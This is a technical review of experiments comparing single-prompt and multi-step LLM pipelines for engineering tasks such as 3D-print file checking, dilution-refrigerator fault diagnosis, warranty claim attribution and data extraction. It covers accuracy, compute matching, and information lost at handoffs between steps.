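Examples don't always help, though. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025), in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, tested GPT-4.1 on lathe programs, each paired with a screenshot of the machine's control screen. The model had to read three indicator lights, check the program and decide whether the machine was in the right state to run it. With seven examples and the full screenshot, it judged the machine's state correctly in 12 of 16 cases, up from 11 without examples, and the program's validity in 15, up from 14. A gain of one case in 16 means very little. But the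 model read the light for the clamp that holds the workpiece correctly in only 5 cases, down from 11.

The last missing control would replace the judge with something much simpler, such as a rule applied to the deviation table. Each defect has its own group of settings, so a rule could pick the defect whose settings deviate most. In the recipe for FDM-Bench, over-extruded files had an extrusion multiplier of 1.3 to 1.6, under-extruded files had 0.6 to 0.9, and good files typically had 1. Most of the spaghetti files had a bed temperature of 35 to 40 °C instead of about 60 °C. A few lines of code using these numbers would probably label more of the 16 files correctly than GPT-4o, which got 10 right.

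That comparison would be unfair, because whoever wrote the rule would know the recipe. The LLM-ADAM files are also harder for a rule, because some of them are misleading. Still, without a rule's score we can't tell how many of the 200 files need a language model's judgement.

*Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (2026) describes a hand-written check of this kind, which rejects print settings likely to fail and calculates risk penalties from an approximation of how the printer lays down each layer. The study also used this check to grade its results because physical tests were too expensive, so it can't show how often rejected settings would produce failed prints.

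Instead of writing a rule, the researchers could train a small classifier on the table. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Porosity Prediction in AM Using FDM* presents defects in this kind of printing as good candidates for machine learning, because many settings interact and trained models can learn such relationships from limited data. With 200 labelled parts, the researchers would have to keep the training and test files separate. A stricter test would train the classifier on one printer and test it on the other, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising one printer's settings. The normalised deviations would help because they put both printers on a common scale.

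### Newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the LLM-ADAM test on newer models or a test of the missing controls. Later work addresses other problems. *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) helps users before printing, but starts from the 3D model of the part instead of the G-code. *Kinematics-Grounded Agentic AI for Robotic Additive Manufacturing Process Planning* (2026) plans how robots print parts, and cites FDM-Bench only as background, for its finding that performance varies a lot between models and tasks.

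The existing results are weak evidence of what a repeat might find. The better a model did with the engineered prompt, the less the pipeline added: 45 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stronger model might know more of the ranges and compare them with fewer mistakes, which would reduce the gap further. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the gap must narrow somewhat as scores approach 100%. A stronger judge might also accept more of the good files, where the pipeline still has the most room to improve.

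## Does splitting still help when both designs get the same information?

Splitting didn't help in the closest engineering test so far. Narisetty and colleagues gave a five-role panel and a single-call classifier the same refrigerator data and worked examples, and the two designs differed by one case in 60. The other engineering comparisons give one design less information or fewer checks. General experiments mostly find little or no advantage from splitting once both designs also use the same amount of computation.

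### Six diagnoses for a refrigerator

A dilution refrigerator circulates helium to reach temperatures between 10 and 35 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Each case in Onnes, which Narisetty and colleagues published in July 2026, contains simulated readings from thermometers, a flow meter and six pressure gauges. Ordinary code writes a short summary of how each reading changed, and both designs receive it.

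The answer is one of six classes. "Normal" needs no explanation. In a heat-load spike, extra heat warms the coldest stage. In a magnet quench, the magnet suddenly releases its stored energy as heat. The researchers tuned the other three faults to look alike on temperature, so that only flow and pressure separate them:

| Fault | Cold stages | Helium flow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium leak | warmer | falls | rises in the outer vacuum chamber |
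| Blocked impedance (a blockage in the helium circuit) | warmer | falls | rises at the condenser |
| Wiring heat ingress (heat entering along the wiring) | warmer | unchanged | unchanged |

Each role in the panel is one call to the model. The Sentinel decides whether something is going wrong, and the Diagnostician names the fault and its severity. The Operator proposes a corrective action, the Guardian approves or blocks it, and the Supervisor combines the four answers into a final verdict. The single-call design detects and names the fault in one step.

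Unlike LLM-ADAM, Onnes has no step that looks up permitted ranges or calculates deviations. The Diagnostician classifies the case from the summary in one call, without seeing the Sentinel's answer, so the panel is close to a single-prompt classifier with four other roles added. The experiment can show whether those roles improve the label, but not whether a separate deviation table would.

### The result on 60 cases

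The researchers tested the six labelled examples and the majority vote over three diagnoses, both separately and together, to find out which addition helped the panel.

| Design | Neither | Voting only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-role panel | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Single call | 0.400 | – | – | 0.983 |

Without examples, the panel diagnosed 30 cases correctly and the single call diagnosed 24. This lead is weak evidence for the panel, because its statistical significance depends on how the correct answers overlap. If the panel was right on all 24 cases that the single call got right, plus six more, an exact paired test gives p = 0.03. If the single call was right on even one case that the panel missed, p rises to at least 0.07.

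With both additions, the score was 60 to 59. The designs may still differ, because the 95% interval for the single call runs from 91% to nearly 100%. Both designs also scored so close to the maximum that a real advantage would have been hard to detect.

The difference in time was much larger. The panel without voting makes five calls and takes about 88 seconds per case, while one call takes about 18 seconds. Voting raises the panel's total to seven calls and 112 seconds. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a single prompt is the right choice if accuracy is all that matters.

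### Why the examples did the work

On a larger set of 200 cases, the panel without examples recognised every magnet quench but none of the 29 helium leaks. It labelled 23 of the leaks as blockages and 16 of the 39 wiring faults as heat-load spikes.

The Diagnostician's prompt may explain this. It lists the six classes and the stage each thermometer belongs to, but not what each pressure gauge measures or which pressure rises in which fault. A leak and a blockage both warm the cold stages and reduce the flow, so a model that can't interpret the gauges has little information to tell them apart. One labelled example of each fault shows the difference directly. With the examples and voting, the panel identified all 29 leaks correctly.

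So the examples probably supplied reference information that the model lacked, much as the manuals did in LLM-ADAM. A written description of the faults might have worked too. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one for an optional sixth role, the Verifier, but switched that role off for their main results.

The examples seem to help more than one model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, examples and voting raised the panel's accuracy on the 200 cases from 0.715 to 0.995, about as much as with Claude Opus 4.8. Both models' final scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the examples and the voting after seeing which kinds of fault the panel confused in the evaluation, although they drew the examples from separate simulations.

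### Methods without a language model

The researchers also ran several conventional methods on the 200 cases:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained model for tables of data | 0.995 |
| Five-role panel with examples and voting | 0.990 |
| Random forest trained on 300 labelled cases | 0.985 |
| Hand-written physics rules | 0.915 |
| Five-role panel without examples | 0.685 |
| Fixed alarm thresholds | 0.245 |

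The random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, classifies a case in 0.18 milliseconds. The physics rules need no training data. They encode what a refrigerator engineer would look for, such as falling flow together with rising pressure in the outer vacuum chamber, and they score 23 points higher than the panel without examples.

The rules depend on clean readings, though. When the researchers added 20% sensor noise, the rules' macro-F1 fell from 0.898 to 0.101, while the random forest still reached 0.701. The researchers expect a language model to degrade gradually too, but they report no language-model score at that noise level.

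The random forest has a different weakness, its need for labelled faults. In a separate test, the best trained model reached 0.42 with only six labelled cases, and trained models needed roughly 120 to 300 cases to match the panel. A simulator can produce labelled cases automatically, but on a real refrigerator a fault has to occur and someone has to diagnose it.

Real faults would also be harder to recognise than simulated ones. A simulated leak can raise the relevant pressure by 300%, while normal noise is only 0.6%. A simple classifier could distinguish the simulated data from real refrigerator logs every time. On less obvious faults, the panel and the single call might both score well below 100%, which would make any difference between them easier to detect.

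### More valid output, mixed effects on meaning

A second engineering test involves generating documents rather than classifying cases. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes RADIANT, which turns written requirements for an underwater vehicle into formal system models. It produces a list of concepts, a small modelling language, a program that builds a model of the vehicle, and a state machine for its safety controller. Software can check whether the language parses and whether the program runs. To check whether the output also has the right meaning, the researchers compare it with a reference they wrote.

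The single-agent version makes one call for each kind of output. In the split version, one agent writes a draft, another checks it and a further one records which requirement led to which element. For some outputs another agent also restructures the draft. If the result fails a final check, a repair agent corrects it. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of three models (single → split):

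| Measure | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-max | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling language parses | 50% → 100% | 0% → 80% | 100% → 100% |
| Program builds a valid model | 0% → 100% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 0% |
| Concepts match the reference (F1) | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Classes in the language match (F1) | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| State machine matches (F1) | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

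Splitting made the output more valid wherever there was room to improve, except that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrote a working program in either version. The effect of splitting on meaning varied. Wei and colleagues made 15 comparisons, so a strict significance threshold is 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033. Three of the differences in meaning are significant at that threshold. DeepSeek-V4's state machines improved, while Qwen3-max's state machines and Claude Sonnet 4.6's classes got worse. The researchers attributed the Claude result to the checking and restructuring agents adding too much.

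Even the gain in validity may not come from dividing the work. In the single-agent runs, Qwen3-max failed every time because it left out the package declaration, a mandatory line. The single-agent version had no check-and-repair loop, so it never got to retry. A single call followed by an ordinary syntax check and a retry might have fixed the error.

For a safety classifier, validity is a smaller problem, because the final answer is one label from a short list. The RADIANT result is more relevant to steps with structured output, such as an extractor that fills in a form.

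### Warranty claims

*Agentic Systems for Failure Attribution and Root Cause Analysis* (Wang, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, does include a single-prompt baseline. The thesis covers vehicle warranty claims in which a workshop replaced the whole engine. A claim records the replacement, but the manufacturer wants to know which component failed first. An experienced engineer identified 357 claims in which the cause was, or probably was, the cylinder head gasket, a seal inside the engine.

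The single-pass version labelled 105 of these claims correctly and the split workflow 301. Wang also tested versions in between:

| Design | Gasket failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 29.4% |
| Single pass with similar past claims | 54.9% |
| Single pass with the list of allowed labels | 61.9% |
| Split workflow without the knowledge base | 79.8% |
| Full split workflow | 84.3% |

Giving the single pass the list of allowed labels closed 32.5 points of the 54.9-point gap between the simplest and fullest designs. The full workflow also has a knowledge base, a set of short notes on typical failures and misleading clues. Without the knowledge base, the split workflow still scored 18 points higher than the single pass with the label list. Some of that difference may come from splitting, but a fairer comparison would give the single pass the past claims as well as the list.

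A more serious problem is that all 357 claims are gasket failures, so a program that always answers "gasket" would score 100%. The split may have helped partly by making the system more likely to give that answer. On a mixed set of 628 claims, the workflow found 315 of the 333 gasket failures but also wrongly flagged 74 of the other 295 claims, or one in four. Wang reports single-pass results only for the 357 gasket claims, so the single pass's false-alarm rate is unknown.

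### Fields without a matched test

No one appears to have made a matched comparison for machining, welding, aviation incident reports or the condition reports that nuclear plants file when equipment or procedures go wrong. Researchers have tested language models in the first three areas, but to answer different questions. For lathe programs, Hashem Pour and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?* (2025) tests GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.6 on judging photographs of welds, with and without descriptions of similar welds. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) compares larger general-purpose models with a small one trained to classify the human factors behind accidents.

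Process safety has no clear example either. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, but it compares language models with conventional diagnostic tools, not one way of organising model calls with another.

One test on computer networks comes closer. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) compares a single pass with several pipelines for diagnosing Wi-Fi faults from recorded traffic. The single pass found only 66.5% of the key evidence. The best pipeline, in which Claude Opus revised a draft by Claude Sonnet, scored 0.964 overall. But a very similar pipeline produced the reference answers, so, as the paper acknowledges, the score partly measures agreement between two similar pipelines.

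### Does the pipeline win because it makes more calls?

Even with the same information, a pipeline usually makes more model calls than a single prompt, and extra calls can raise accuracy without splitting the task. The simplest way to use them is to ask the same question several times and take a vote. A pipeline that is more accurate than one call may therefore be less accurate than a vote over several calls.

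Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example based on experiments by Choi and colleagues with 14 combinations of model and test. One call averaged 67.0%. Five agents that debated their answers averaged 71.5%, which looks like a gain of 4.5 points. A vote over five separate answers, with no debate, reached 74.7%. The apparent gain splits into two parts:

- debate − one call = (debate − vote) + (vote − one call)
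- 4.5 = −3.1 + 7.6

Asking five times helped, but the debate took away some of the benefit. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents outperformed a single call. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several samples instead of one.

The PACE paper proposes a rule for reading such results. A gain counts in favour of the team only if the design it was compared with used at least as many resources, and a tie or loss counts against the team only if that design used no more. Under this rule, the panel's 10-point lead in Onnes without examples doesn't count in its favour, because the panel made five calls and the single-call design made one. The near-tie with examples is evidence against a large advantage for the panel, because the single-call design used fewer calls.

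LLM-ADAM also made at least two calls for each print file, while the single prompt made one. In the PACE audit, extra samples raised a single agent's score by only 3.6 points on average. The tasks were different, but voting over extra samples looks unlikely to close a 28-point gap. The missing manuals are a more serious objection to the comparison.

Another way to equalise the designs is to limit how much the model reasons before it answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives both designs the same budget of thinking tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the best judge in LLM-ADAM, got these scores on questions that require several facts:

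| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 48.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| 2,000 | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| 5,000 | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 51.6% |

The pipeline clearly leads only at the smallest budget, where the comparison isn't quite equal. It produced 527 words of visible output, compared with 138 for the single agent, so it could do some of its reasoning outside the budget. A model that already reasons at length before answering has less to gain from working in steps.

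Other tests that matched computation had similar results. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents scored 1.5 points higher than a single agent with the same number of calls, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). When the team used two to three times as much computation as the single agent, it only tied.

*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a split that looks more like an engineering pipeline. It divided solving maths word problems into four steps: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the answer and formatting it. The tests used small open models with thinking switched off. One direct call beat the four-step pipeline on three of four models, by 12.5 to 31.7 points. On the fourth, the pipeline led by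 5.8 points, which could have been chance. A three-step version tied with the direct call on all four. Each later step received only the previous step's output, so part of the loss may come from information that earlier steps failed to pass on.

### What a split can add in theory

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that when every call has access to the same case and documents, messages between the calls can't add information about the right answer, because the models derive each message from material that was already available. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. An ideal reader would therefore gain nothing from the messages.

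Unlike an ideal reader, a real model can still benefit from splitting, either from the extra computation or from having less to deal with at once. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a fresh call with a short input lowers the chance of an error in a step, because the model has less text to attend to, but the handover between calls can introduce new errors. On very long tasks, shorter inputs can prevent more errors than the handovers add. The paper cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps.

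Under this theory, splitting was unlikely to help in Onnes, because its summary takes up only about 340 tokens. Splitting should help more with a long print file or a building code, but confirming that prediction would require a matched test on long engineering documents.

### Do stronger models need the split less?

Some evidence suggests that splitting still helps. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs across several applications and found that multiple agents helped less as the underlying models improved.

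*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) estimates from a statistical model that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from two fitted terms, a benefit of 0.040 for adding agents and a penalty of 0.236 for each standard deviation by which the single agent's score exceeds the average. They cancel when that score is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to about 45%. The threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 further combinations of model and test.

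The threshold is still a rough guide. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the penalty term loses its statistical significance after a correction for related results, and that the original researchers present the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal law. LLM-ADAM also doesn't fit the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.5% with the best single prompt, above the threshold, yet the pipelines added 28 points. The rule comes from tasks very different from checking print files, but the mismatch would also be expected if much of LLM-ADAM's gain came from the manuals.

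Chance alone can also make stronger single agents seem to benefit less from splitting, because the gain is the pipeline's score minus the single agent's score. If a single agent scores higher by luck, the measured gain falls by the same amount. This may partly explain why the gain falls from 45 to 35 to 28 points across the three models in LLM-ADAM.

Weak models don't reliably benefit from a split, either. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a five-role pipeline built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did worse than one call when the roles exchanged structured data instead of plain text. In the maths experiment by Bu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four models, dropped the most, from 51.7% with one call to 20.0% with the four-step pipeline. A weak model has more chances to make a mistake when it performs every step, even though it may need more help.

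A medical study found the opposite for its small model. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) compares a single call with a staged pipeline on the same patients and data. With the main model, the pipeline did better in one of eleven comparisons, and the other ten showed no distinguishable difference. With a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, the single call lost accuracy and the pipeline recovered some of it.

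The expectation that better models will make pipelines unnecessary in engineering is still untested. A test would have to compare both designs, given the same information, on a weak model and a strong one. Onnes has the right pair of designs, a panel and a single call, but Narisetty and colleagues used their second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only to repeat the comparison between the panel and the random forest.

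## What is lost when one step hands its output to the next?

Every step after the first works from an earlier step's output. If the extractor writes 235 °C where the file lists 205 °C, the code subtracts correctly but from the wrong number. If the extractor omits the fan speed, the later steps may leave cooling out of the analysis. A single prompt avoids both problems because the model has the whole case when it chooses the label.

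### How small extraction errors add up

GPT-5.4-mini, the best extractor that Eslaminia and colleagues tested for LLM-ADAM, got 94.4% of the values right, and each file has 18 values. If the errors were independent, the share of files without a single error would be:

- 0.944¹⁸ ≈ 0.35

About two files in three would then reach the comparison with at least one wrong value. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) calls the share of values that are right "field accuracy" and the share of documents with every value right "document accuracy". Document accuracy is much harder to raise. With 18 values per file, even 99% field accuracy leaves an error in about one file in six, and 95% document accuracy requires about 99.7% field accuracy.

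The 35% is only an estimate, because extraction errors often come in groups. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test on business documents, includes an old typewritten form about a disposal well. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, got five fields of this form wrong through a single slip. It returned no value for one line and then gave each of the next four lines the value from the line above. It reported 60,922 for a quantity whose true value was 17.

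If errors cluster in a few files, more files have none. GPT-5.4-mini made about 20 errors in LLM-ADAM's 20 extraction files. Its 94.4% average doesn't show how many files were entirely correct, which could be none if each file had one error, or 18 if two files had all of them.

### Why most labels were still right

The best LLM-ADAM pipeline labelled 87.5% of files correctly, far more than the 35.4% that the independent estimate gives for files with perfect extraction. If that estimate is right and every file with perfect extraction got the correct label, then about 81% of the files with an extraction error did too: (0.875 − 0.354) / (1 − 0.354) ≈ 0.81.

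Many extraction errors can't affect the label. A wrong retraction length matters little in a file that plainly under-extrudes. An error also has to move a value across a limit, or well away from one, to change the deviation much. If the file sets the temperature to 205 °C and the extractor records 215 °C, both values are within a range of 190 to 220 °C, so the deviation is zero either way.

The extracted values differed from the true ones by 3.5% on average, but that average includes all the correct values. If the correct values contributed almost nothing to it, the wrong ones, which made up 5.6% of the total, were off by about 60% on average (3.5 / 0.056). Some of them must have produced large false deviations or hidden real ones.

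The judge can correct some of these errors by checking a suspicious value against the G-code. The mix of test files probably also limited the harm, because most were defective, and a false deviation does the most harm in a good file, where it may be the only apparent sign of a defect. The published results don't show how many of the false alarms came from wrongly extracted values.

Inherited mistakes can be a minor problem, judging by another pipeline for which researchers did trace the errors. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes a process that sorts reviews of scientific papers, groups the opinions in them and then decides which are correct. On 50 papers annotated by people, the sorting was 85% accurate and the grouping 93%. Yet entries with a faulty earlier step accounted for only 15.7% of the final errors along one path through the pipeline and 3.2% along the other. Most of the errors arose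 in the last step, even though its input was correct.

Errors that get through become harder to catch in later steps. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows invented claims through a chain of language-model agents that research, analyse, write and review. The probability that a claim escapes detection rises from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last. Adding a check at the end of the chain reduced the share of surviving errors only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because by then the agents had rewritten the material that a checker would need. For example, a checker can easily compare a wrong temperature in an extraction table with the file, but not after a later step has replaced the number with "cooling appears adequate for this material".

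### Extraction accuracy in other fields

Accuracy varies so much between kinds of document that LLM-ADAM's 94.4% is a poor guide to accuracy on a different task. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.998 for one measure of a drug's potency and 1.000 for its units. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) found that only 49.0% of the values Claude Sonnet 5 returned were correct on CORD, a hard set of 800 documents.

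*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) shows a kind of error that engineers should expect. In this study, GPT-5.6 Luna collected experiments on breaking down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles, from published papers. On 24 papers with 295 known experiments, the model reached an F1 of 0.780 for whole experiments, but the scoring was lenient and could count a record as correct with two of its ten scored fields completely wrong.

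A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each of the 3,942 records in the full collection with its paper and accepted 67.5% as written. When people reviewed 120 of the model's proposed corrections, they found that 49% fixed a real error and 48% replaced one acceptable entry with another, so the records it didn't accept were not necessarily wrong.

Most of the proposed corrections concerned the masses of catalyst and solvent. Chemistry papers often give the absolute amounts once, in the methods section, and then only ratios in the results table. An extractor that reads the table without the methods section gets the ratios right but the masses wrong. An engineering test log can be laid out the same way, with the rated load at the top and percentages below it, and wrong values extracted from it would look plausible.

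Requiring the model to cite the passages behind each record is a simple precaution that may help. When bin Javaid and colleagues did this, F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.780, but with three repeats of each version, the difference could still be chance (p = 0.079).

Splitting the extraction itself can make it worse. In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) tested this on descriptions of digital twins, computer models that exchange data with the physical systems they represent. Six open models had to look for 21 characteristics in each of five papers. With the whole paper in one call, their average accuracy ranged from 71% to 99%, depending on the model and the paper. This score measures only whether a model correctly identified each characteristic as present or absent, so a model could be marked correct even if it described the characteristic wrongly.

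The researchers then divided the characteristics into six groups and made a separate call for each, supplying only the passages that a search had found for that group. Accuracy fell by 18.5% on average relative to the undivided version, although they had expected the narrower task to help. The larger models had the biggest drops, with gpt-oss-20b falling from 96.2% to 41.7% on one paper. Fiter and colleagues suspect that these models used only the passages they received and reported that the rest was not in the document. Because the test changed both the grouping and the supplied text, the search may have caused more of the drop than the split did.

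The effect on the next step, in which a model had to turn the extracted characteristics into a formal description that software could validate, is more worrying. On that same paper, gpt-oss-20b produced a valid description at the first attempt in 28% of runs after undivided extraction and in 88% after the split. So many characteristics were missing after the split that the model had less to describe and therefore fewer chances to make a mistake. Someone monitoring only this second step would have wrongly concluded that the split had greatly improved the results.

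A study of farming experiments, *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), also found that direct extraction generally worked best. A two-step version, which first reduced each paper to tagged blocks of evidence, sometimes lost context. A version with several agents carried mistakes from its first extraction into later steps, and it produced fifteen records from one paper with two experiments.

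### The price of not seeing the original

In these extraction studies, errors and missing context are hard to separate. *The Decomposition Tax*, which Bu and colleagues published in September 2026, isolates the missing context. The researchers ran the same pipeline in two versions. In the strict version, the first step reads the problem and every later step reads only the previous step's output. In the full version, each later step is re-grounded, so it also sees the original problem. Everything else about the pipeline stays the same, including the limit on output length. The researchers define the decomposition tax as the difference:

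- tax = accuracy of the full version − accuracy of the strict version

The experiments covered 21 open-weight models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. GSM-Hard contains word problems with awkward numbers, and MATH-500 contains competition problems. Each test used 200 problems. The main pipeline has four steps, which list the quantities and the question, write the arithmetic expressions, solve the problem, and put the answer in a fixed format.

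The largest loss was for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500:

| Design | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Strict pipeline | 15.0% |
| Full pipeline | 55.5% |
| Single call | 79.5% |

The handoff loss here is 40.5 points, the amount recovered by re-grounding, which lets every step see the original problem. That is 63% of the gap between the strict pipeline and the single call, which is also the median share recovered across the cases where the single call led clearly. The other 24 points are lost to splitting even when every step can see the problem. Re-grounding rarely makes splitting worthwhile on these problems. Across all 104 tests of the four-step design, the re-grounded pipeline beat the single call in only 17 and scored 12 points lower on average.

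Gemma 3 12B is an extreme case, but the loss was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard. Newer models also lose accuracy. Gemma 4 12B solves 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems in one call, but it scores 37 points lower in the strict pipeline than in the full one.

The full version also gives the model more text to read, which might itself help. To test this on GSM-Hard, the researchers showed the later steps a placebo version of each problem, with the same layout but all but at most one word replaced by blanks. This added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem. Accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models tested, so length alone didn't help. Showing half of the words also recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. The researchers didn't test what a strict pipeline could do with extra computation, such as a second attempt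 at each problem.

### What the first step leaves out

A step can list every quantity in a problem correctly and still leave out information needed to solve it. Suppose a tank holds 240 litres. One pump removes 15 litres a minute for 6 minutes, a second pump then removes a third of what is left, and the task is to find how much remains. The first step might write "240 litres; 15 litres per minute; 6 minutes; one third; find the remaining volume". Every item is correct, but the list given to the next step doesn't specify whether the third refers to the full tank or to what was left after the first pump. The right answer is 240 − 90 − 50 = 100 litres. Using a third of the full tank would give 240 − 90 − 80 = 70 litres.

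Bu and colleagues tested the remedy this suggests. In a three-step pipeline, they varied whether the first step passed on only the quantities and the question or also "every relationship stated between them", and whether it wrote a list or prose. Gemma 3 12B paid these taxes on MATH-500:

| Instruction to the first step | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |
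| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |

When the message was a list, the few extra words reduced the loss in the handoff from 36.5 to 7.0 points. They reduced it for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. The form of the message had a less consistent effect, with prose doing better than a list for seven of the nine models on MATH-500.

An extractor that fills in a form is close to the worst case in that table, since a form is a list of quantities. In a print file, the relationships are conditions such as "the fan runs at 100%, but only from layer 5". A field for fan speed would record the 100% without the condition. LLM-ADAM's extractor has some room for such conditions in its free-text notes. An instruction to record when each setting applies and what it depends on would be easy to add, but nobody seems to have measured its effect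 on extraction from a print file.

### Where to show the original again

If only one later step can see the original input, it should be the step right after information is lost, even though an earlier step affects everything that follows. Bu and colleagues compared the two choices in a pipeline where the first step restates the problem fully and the second condenses it. Giving the original problem to the step that reads the condensed version worked better than giving it to the step that writes it, for all seven models and on both sets of problems. On MATH-500, giving it to the earlier step was slightly worse than giving it to neither, again for all seven models.

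For Gemma 3 12B, re-grounding every step recovered 25.0 points, and re-grounding only the step after the loss recovered 23.5. Re-grounding only the step before the loss made the result 2.5 points worse. Re-grounding the earlier step probably doesn't help because that step still has to condense its output, which discards the information again however well the step analyzes the problem.

The researchers also tried to predict which steps would lose accuracy from the handoff, using a rule based on the kind of message and whether the next step was allowed to reason afresh. They fixed the predictions in advance, and the rule failed. A developer therefore has to experiment to find which handoff reduces accuracy, re-grounding one step at a time and recording the change.

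LLM-ADAM already follows the advice about placement, because its re-grounded judge comes after the extractor has reduced the file to a form. The large losses in the mathematics tests are therefore no reason to expect similar ones there, although re-grounding can't restore commands that the shortening removed. Eslaminia and colleagues didn't report a version without the G-code, which would have shown how much the judge relies on it. Re-grounding also makes the label harder to audit, because the label may depend on something that isn't in the table.

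The size of the tax may not carry over to engineering. Bu and colleagues measured it on two mathematics benchmarks with one family of pipelines, and they say they don't know whether their advice applies to pipelines that retrieve documents, write code or use tools. On the one non-mathematical task they could measure cleanly, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons across two models. It ranged from −5.0 to 7.5 points, compared with 15.5 to 27.0 points for the same designs on MATH-500.

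In a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a Claude model answered questions by first answering sub-questions. Its accuracy was 85.6% when it did this in one context and 81.8% when it answered each sub-question in a separate context. A loss of about four points may be a more realistic expectation outside mathematics, but neither this result nor the mathematics one comes from a task with machine files, manuals and permitted ranges.

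### Structured messages and plain text

Ordinary code can compare numbers only if the extractor delivers them in a fixed structure. The usual choice is JSON, a text format that labels each value with the name of its field. For a small model, producing it can be costly, as the five-role pipeline in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* shows. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on school-level maths problems:

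| Design | Accuracy | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 75.0% | 500 |
| Five roles, JSON messages | 45.0% | 200 |
| Five roles, plain-text messages | 82.0% | 500 |

The 37-point gap between the two pipelines is far too large to be due to chance, even though the samples differ in size. According to the paper, the model produced malformed JSON 30 to 40% of the time. The software passed this broken text on, so the next role had only fragments to work from. By the third or fourth role, the output had strayed far from the original question.

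The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the format, because the researchers also rewrote the roles' instructions for the plain-text version. The 82.0% also isn't evidence that five roles are better than one call. The same study tested a design in which the model answers and then checks its answer. The first of those two calls used a different prompt from the direct call and scored 85.4%, so a better-worded single prompt would have beaten the whole pipeline. On a programming test, the plain-text pipeline scored 81.7% and the direct call 96.3%.

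Malformed messages are much less of a problem with stronger models and software that enforces the structure. In the chemistry study by bin Javaid and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna processed 1,026 papers without an unreadable output. Very long forms can still cause failures. An unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench* (2026) includes a form with 369 fields. The six models tested returned valid JSON in only 107 of 210 attempts, and 72.9% of the fields in those valid outputs were correct.

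Valid JSON can also come with worse reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems, with and without a prescribed format. All six open-weight models did worse on average with a format, by 1 to 7 points when the software didn't enforce it. Asking for the format caused most of the loss. Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, had no average loss when the software didn't enforce the format. Enforcing JSON was mostly harmless, but GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on the mathematics problems when the software forced it to write XML, another structured format.

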